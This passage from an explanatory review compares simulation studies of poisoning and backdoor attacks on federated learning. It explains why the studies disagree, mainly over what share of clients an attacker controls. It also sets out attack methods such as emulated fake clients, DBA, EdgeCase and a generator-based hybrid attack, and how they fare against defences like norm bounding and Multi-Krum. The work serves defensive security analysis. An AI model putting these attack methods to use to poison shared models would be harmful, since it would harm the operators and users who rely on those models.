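| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their figures are inconsistent. For model poisoning on FEMNIST, they report an accuracy loss of 10 percentage points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section. For data poisoning, they report 2 points in the introduction but about 5 in the results, so model poisoning is the worse attack in the introduction and data poisoning is worse in the results. They also give the accuracy on Purchase without an attack as 85.4% in the introduction but 81.2% in the appendix.

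Chance could explain some of this. The model poisoner takes part in only two or three of the 500 FEMNIST rounds, and the timing of those rounds can vary a lot between runs. For the other two datasets, 0.01% of clients is less than one client, at a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10 and half a client for Purchase. The simulation must have represented these attackers in some other way, perhaps by having a compromised client appear in a small share of rounds.

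The measure of damage is a bigger problem. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in *any* round, with and without an attack. Against plain averaging, the model poisoner sends an enormous update, and they write that the model then stops learning altogether. In the FEMNIST system, there is a 50% chance that this happens within the first 140 rounds and a 92% chance that it happens within the full 500.

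The reported loss is therefore the improvement the model missed after the attack. The final model would usually be useless, so an operator would get the reported accuracy only by noticing the collapse and restoring an earlier version. Saving earlier versions is easy, but the attacker can repeat the attack unless the server excludes the malicious client or limits the size of its updates.

### Norm bounding works against rare attackers

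The results for norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are more convincing. Within the proposed ranges, no untargeted attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. In most settings, this was still true when the attacker controlled 1% of the clients.

Norm bounding worked about as well as the other two rules and requires much less computation. A large system may use 5,000 clients in a round, and Multi-Krum would then have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates.

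Norm bounding does not work equally well in every situation. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning was effective against it when the attacker controlled 10% of the clients. They also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy fell by up to five points with norm bounding, probably because small shifts added up over the rounds, but Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected.

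PoisonedFL exploits this accumulation, but this study predates it and does not test it. In Xie and colleagues' standard PoisonedFL experiments, fake clients made up 16.7% of all clients. With 0.1%, an attacker facing norm bounding would have about 1/167 as much influence on an average round. They did not test shares this small, so it is unclear whether PoisonedFL could still do harm over a very long training run.

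### Backdoors under random selection

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. They note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even into a system with strong defences, so their reassuring results do not extend to backdoors.

Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with TFLlib, a simulation framework they built to make evaluations more realistic. The server selected 10 of 100 clients at random in each round and combined their updates by weighted averaging, without any defence. The attacker controlled 1% to 10% of the clients. Training lasted 2,000 rounds on two image datasets and 500 on two text and two tabular datasets.

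Two of the six attacks, model replacement and Neurotoxin, appeared earlier in the discussion of how long backdoors last. DBA splits the pattern that triggers the backdoor among the compromised clients. EdgeCase uses inputs that honest clients rarely have. CerP coordinates the poison across compromised clients, and A3FL adapts the attack during training. The last two were tested only on images.

Many papers report how often a backdoor works after the final round, which can be misleading if its success fluctuates. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the average success rate over the last 10% of rounds and its standard deviation, which they call a variance. Suppose a backdoor's success rate alternates between 20% and 100% and ends at 100%. The final-round figure would be 100%, but the average would be 60%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. They calculate the same two figures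 for accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a sharp drop there could reveal the attack.

In the "ideal" setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. The results in the "practical" setting varied much more:

| Dataset | Task | Results in the practical setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | Several attacks kept a high success rate, but some fluctuated strongly |
| FEMNIST | Handwriting | Some attacks fluctuated strongly |
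| AG News | News topics | Several attacks succeeded, and the stronger ones did little harm to ordinary accuracy |
| IMDB | Film reviews | Similar to AG News |
| Purchase100 | Shopping records | DBA succeeded at one share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there; model replacement largely failed |
| Texas100 | Hospital records | EdgeCase succeeded at every share tested; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse |

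EdgeCase's result on the hospital records is probably the most worrying, because the backdoor worked consistently and ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. The choice of inputs may explain this. If honest clients have almost no similar records, their training does little to correct the false records.

More attackers did not always produce a stronger backdoor. This may be because the backdoor competes with the main task, or it may be due to chance in which clients were selected.

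### Why the drop in success is hard to explain

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to random participation, a small number of attackers, and differences between clients, but they did not vary these factors separately. By their definitions, the ideal and practical settings differ in three ways: how unevenly the data is distributed, how much training each client does, and how often an update fails to arrive. They describe the same random selection of 10 clients for all benchmarks, so the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of random participation.

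The paper simulates differences between devices by giving each client two scores, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and cut off to keep only values from 0 to 1. A client with a higher device score does less local training, and one with a higher communication score is more likely to lose its update. In the practical setting, the curve's spread parameter is 0.1. This gives an average score of 0.25 if the parameter is a variance, or 0.08 if it is a standard deviation, so most clients are close to the ideal score of 0. The paper gives no formula for turning a score into lost updates or shorter training.

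Random losses also affect honest and malicious clients alike, so they should barely change the attacker's average share. That makes uneven data and unequal training more plausible causes of the drop, but only separate experiments could confirm this. The data was not very uneven either. The parameter that controls unevenness was 0.9, while other studies often use 0.5, which produces larger differences.

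The attackers were also less restricted than the word "practical" suggests. An attacker with 1% of the clients controls one client, which the server selects in a tenth of all rounds. This is about 50 times in 500 rounds, compared with two or three times for the model poisoner in the FEMNIST simulation.

The results for model replacement also need some caution. This attack depends on enlarging the false update, but Chen and colleagues argue that practical attackers should never do this and exclude it from their threat model. They do not give the scaling factors they used, but if they left out the enlargement, the attack's failure on Purchase100 is not surprising. TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks, but the paper omits those results because they were incomplete.

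### A benchmark with many attackers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which compares 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each combination with even and uneven data, and with two training methods, one in which clients send an update after a single training step and one in which they train for longer first.

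Every client took part in every round. The attacker controlled 4 of 20 clients in the experiments with longer training and apparently 24 of 50 in those with single steps. The table averages results over both training methods and both kinds of data. Average accuracy without an attack was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. "Targeted success" covers six backdoor attacks and a form of label flipping aimed at a particular wrong answer.

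| Rule | MNIST: accuracy under model poisoning | CIFAR-10: accuracy under model poisoning | MNIST: targeted success | CIFAR-10: targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
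| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

Norm bounding helped against model poisoning but did almost nothing against targeted attacks. An operator who follows the advice of Shejwalkar and colleagues may therefore be safe from general damage but still open to backdoors. Multi-Krum did much better against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but with uneven data and single training steps, its ordinary accuracy during these attacks averaged 52%, compared with 70% for the median. FLTrust did best in three of the four columns, but it needs clean data on the server.

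On MNIST, model poisoning did more damage with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean than with plain averaging. However, 24 of the 50 clients were attackers, and Krum's guarantee requires more than 2 × 24 + 2 = 50 clients for that many attackers. Half of the benchmark apparently tests Krum and Multi-Krum under conditions Krum was not designed for.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model poisoning does more harm when clients send an update after every step. But the attacker's share of clients could alone explain the difference, if it was 48% in the experiments with an update after every step and 20% in the others.

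Simple attacks did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3%, compared with 50.5% for the Fang attack and 70.1% for Little Is Enough. An attacker with this many clients may gain little from careful optimisation.

In another test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the attacker's share from 10% to 48%, and accuracy fell by 15 points under random noise, 31 under the Fang attack and 35 under sign flipping. Even 10% is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning and 1,000 times their limit for model poisoning.

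### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Shejwalkar and colleagues call federated learning highly robust in practice, but Xie and colleagues call it considerably less robust than previously thought. The table shows how much their settings differ.

| Study | Clients | Attacker's share | Average number of attackers per round | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 34,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.005 to 0.05 | Untargeted attacks cost at most about one point with robust rules |
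| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 1% to 10% | 0.1 to 1 | Some backdoors persist without a defence |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 or 50 | 20%, or apparently 48% | 4 or 24 | Most defences leave serious damage with uneven data |
| Xie and colleagues, standard | 1,440 | 16.7% | 24 | Models at or near random guessing in 29 of 45 cases |

The number of attackers per round differs between the studies by a factor of several thousand, so these results can all be correct. The studies also agree more closely where their settings overlap. Shejwalkar and colleagues found effective attacks on norm bounding with 10% of clients, and Chen and colleagues found backdoors that fail with the same share. The studies mainly disagree about what share of clients an attacker can control, which none of these experiments can determine.

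The length of training also matters. Xie and colleagues trained for at least 6,000 rounds, which gave small shifts time to accumulate, while most of the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues lasted 500 or 1,000. The measures of damage also differ. An attack that ruins the model in the last round would have no effect on the highest accuracy reached during training, a small effect on an average over the last 10% of rounds, and a very large effect on the final error rate.

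### Fake clients change the price of an attack

The low limits for production systems assume that every compromised client is a real device. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), which introduced the attack of that name, describes a much cheaper method, in which an attacker runs many simulated Android phones on one computer with free software. The attacker fully controls the simulated phones from the start, and they have no owners who might notice malware.

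An attacker could reach a share of 10% or more in a small or medium system by adding fake clients. The standard test by Xie and colleagues has 240 fake clients for 1,200 real ones. Matching that ratio in a system with a million real clients would take 200,000 fake ones, and the operator would be more likely to notice so many new accounts.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, try to reconcile these two lines of research by matching attackers to systems:

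- **Compromised clients** are the main threat to systems such as Gboard and Siri, which they regard as well protected against fake clients. The attacker has to break into real devices and typically controls less than 1% of the clients.
- **Fake clients** are a threat to less secure platforms, and to models that train on the accounts of a social network with many fake users. The attacker may control more than 10% of the clients.
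- A **hybrid attack** combines the two, for example in a network of security cameras or wi-fi routers. The attacker compromises a few real devices and uses their data to make a large number of fake clients more convincing.

In the hybrid attack, the attacker trains an image generator on the stolen data. The generated images resemble those of honest clients, so the attacker can use them to estimate honest updates and then apply an existing model-poisoning attack that needs a sample of such updates, such as Min-Max. Mozaffari and colleagues tested the hybrid attack on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. Images from a network of cameras would be harder to imitate if those from a few cameras did not represent the rest.

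Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator who faces millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it means their conclusion applies only to systems that already keep fake clients out. Fake accounts are common elsewhere, and their paper cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year.

Besides checking that each client is a genuine device, an operator could make new clients wait before taking part. That would slow an attacker who creates thousands of accounts at once, but it would also delay contributions from real new users and would not stop a patient attacker.

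### Hospitals, banks and insiders

For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that train on data from their customers or patients. The attacker controlled some of these people, each of whom supplied up to 100 times the usual amount of data. Data poisoning had a negligible effect even with plain averaging, whether these people were spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few.

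If the attacker in this test controls 0.1% of the people and each supplies 100 times the usual amount of data, false examples work out to about 9% of all data. If those people all belong to one of the 50 organisations, false examples make up 84% of its data, but the other 49 organisations are clean and outweigh it. In a federation of five hospitals, only four clean ones would be left to outweigh the poisoned one. Organisations can also inspect their data for wrong labels, though this takes experts' time. Shejwalkar and colleagues left attacks that use correctly labelled but manipulated data for future work.

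The researchers did not test model poisoning in training among organizations such as banks and hospitals because they consider it impractical there. These organizations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and an attacker would have to stay inside their systems throughout training. The researchers point out that large data breaches are usually brief and only steal information.

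By this argument, such attacks are less likely, but with plain averaging a single compromised hospital could still control every round. Contracts may not prevent this. The same paper describes competing banks as clients that do not trust one another, and suggests that a company might poison a competitor's service to gain an advantage. A bank that wants a better model than its partners could have a similar motive.

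Robust rules take little computation at this size. With ten clients, Multi-Krum compares only 45 pairs of updates. The bigger problem is that the server may discard updates from a hospital whose patients differ from those at the other hospitals, and that hospital may have joined because its patients are underrepresented.

An insider at the company that makes the app who can change the software on every phone could also control far more than 0.1% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this case because such an insider could probably control the server as well. This is a reasonable limit for a study of malicious clients, but it doesn't reduce the risk. No aggregation rule helps if most clients run malicious software, so the operator would have to rely on independent review of every software release, which takes staff time and delays updates.

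### What deployed systems use

When Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed applications such as Gboard, Siri and WeBank, they found that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use. More recent software offers a little more choice. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, IBM's offers Krum, and Alibaba's FederatedScope offers Krum and Bulyan. Flower, one of the five academic platforms, also offers both. The list doesn't show how many operators use these options.

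Some systems may have a form of norm bounding without describing it as a defence against poisoning. Twelve of the fourteen platforms support differential privacy, and many versions of it limit the size of each contribution before adding noise. This limit helps against poisoning if the server enforces it on whole updates, but a model poisoner can skip it if the client's own software applies it. The noise also reduces accuracy.

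Stronger aggregation rules are rare partly because they are slow. In a test on MNIST by Zhang and colleagues, the median, Krum, Multi-Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Privacy is another reason, since four of the nine industrial platforms offer secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that these rules need.

All four studies compared above are simulations, partly because the data of production systems is private. Even a long period without known attacks on live systems would be weak evidence of safety, because operators can easily miss a backdoor or a small loss of accuracy.
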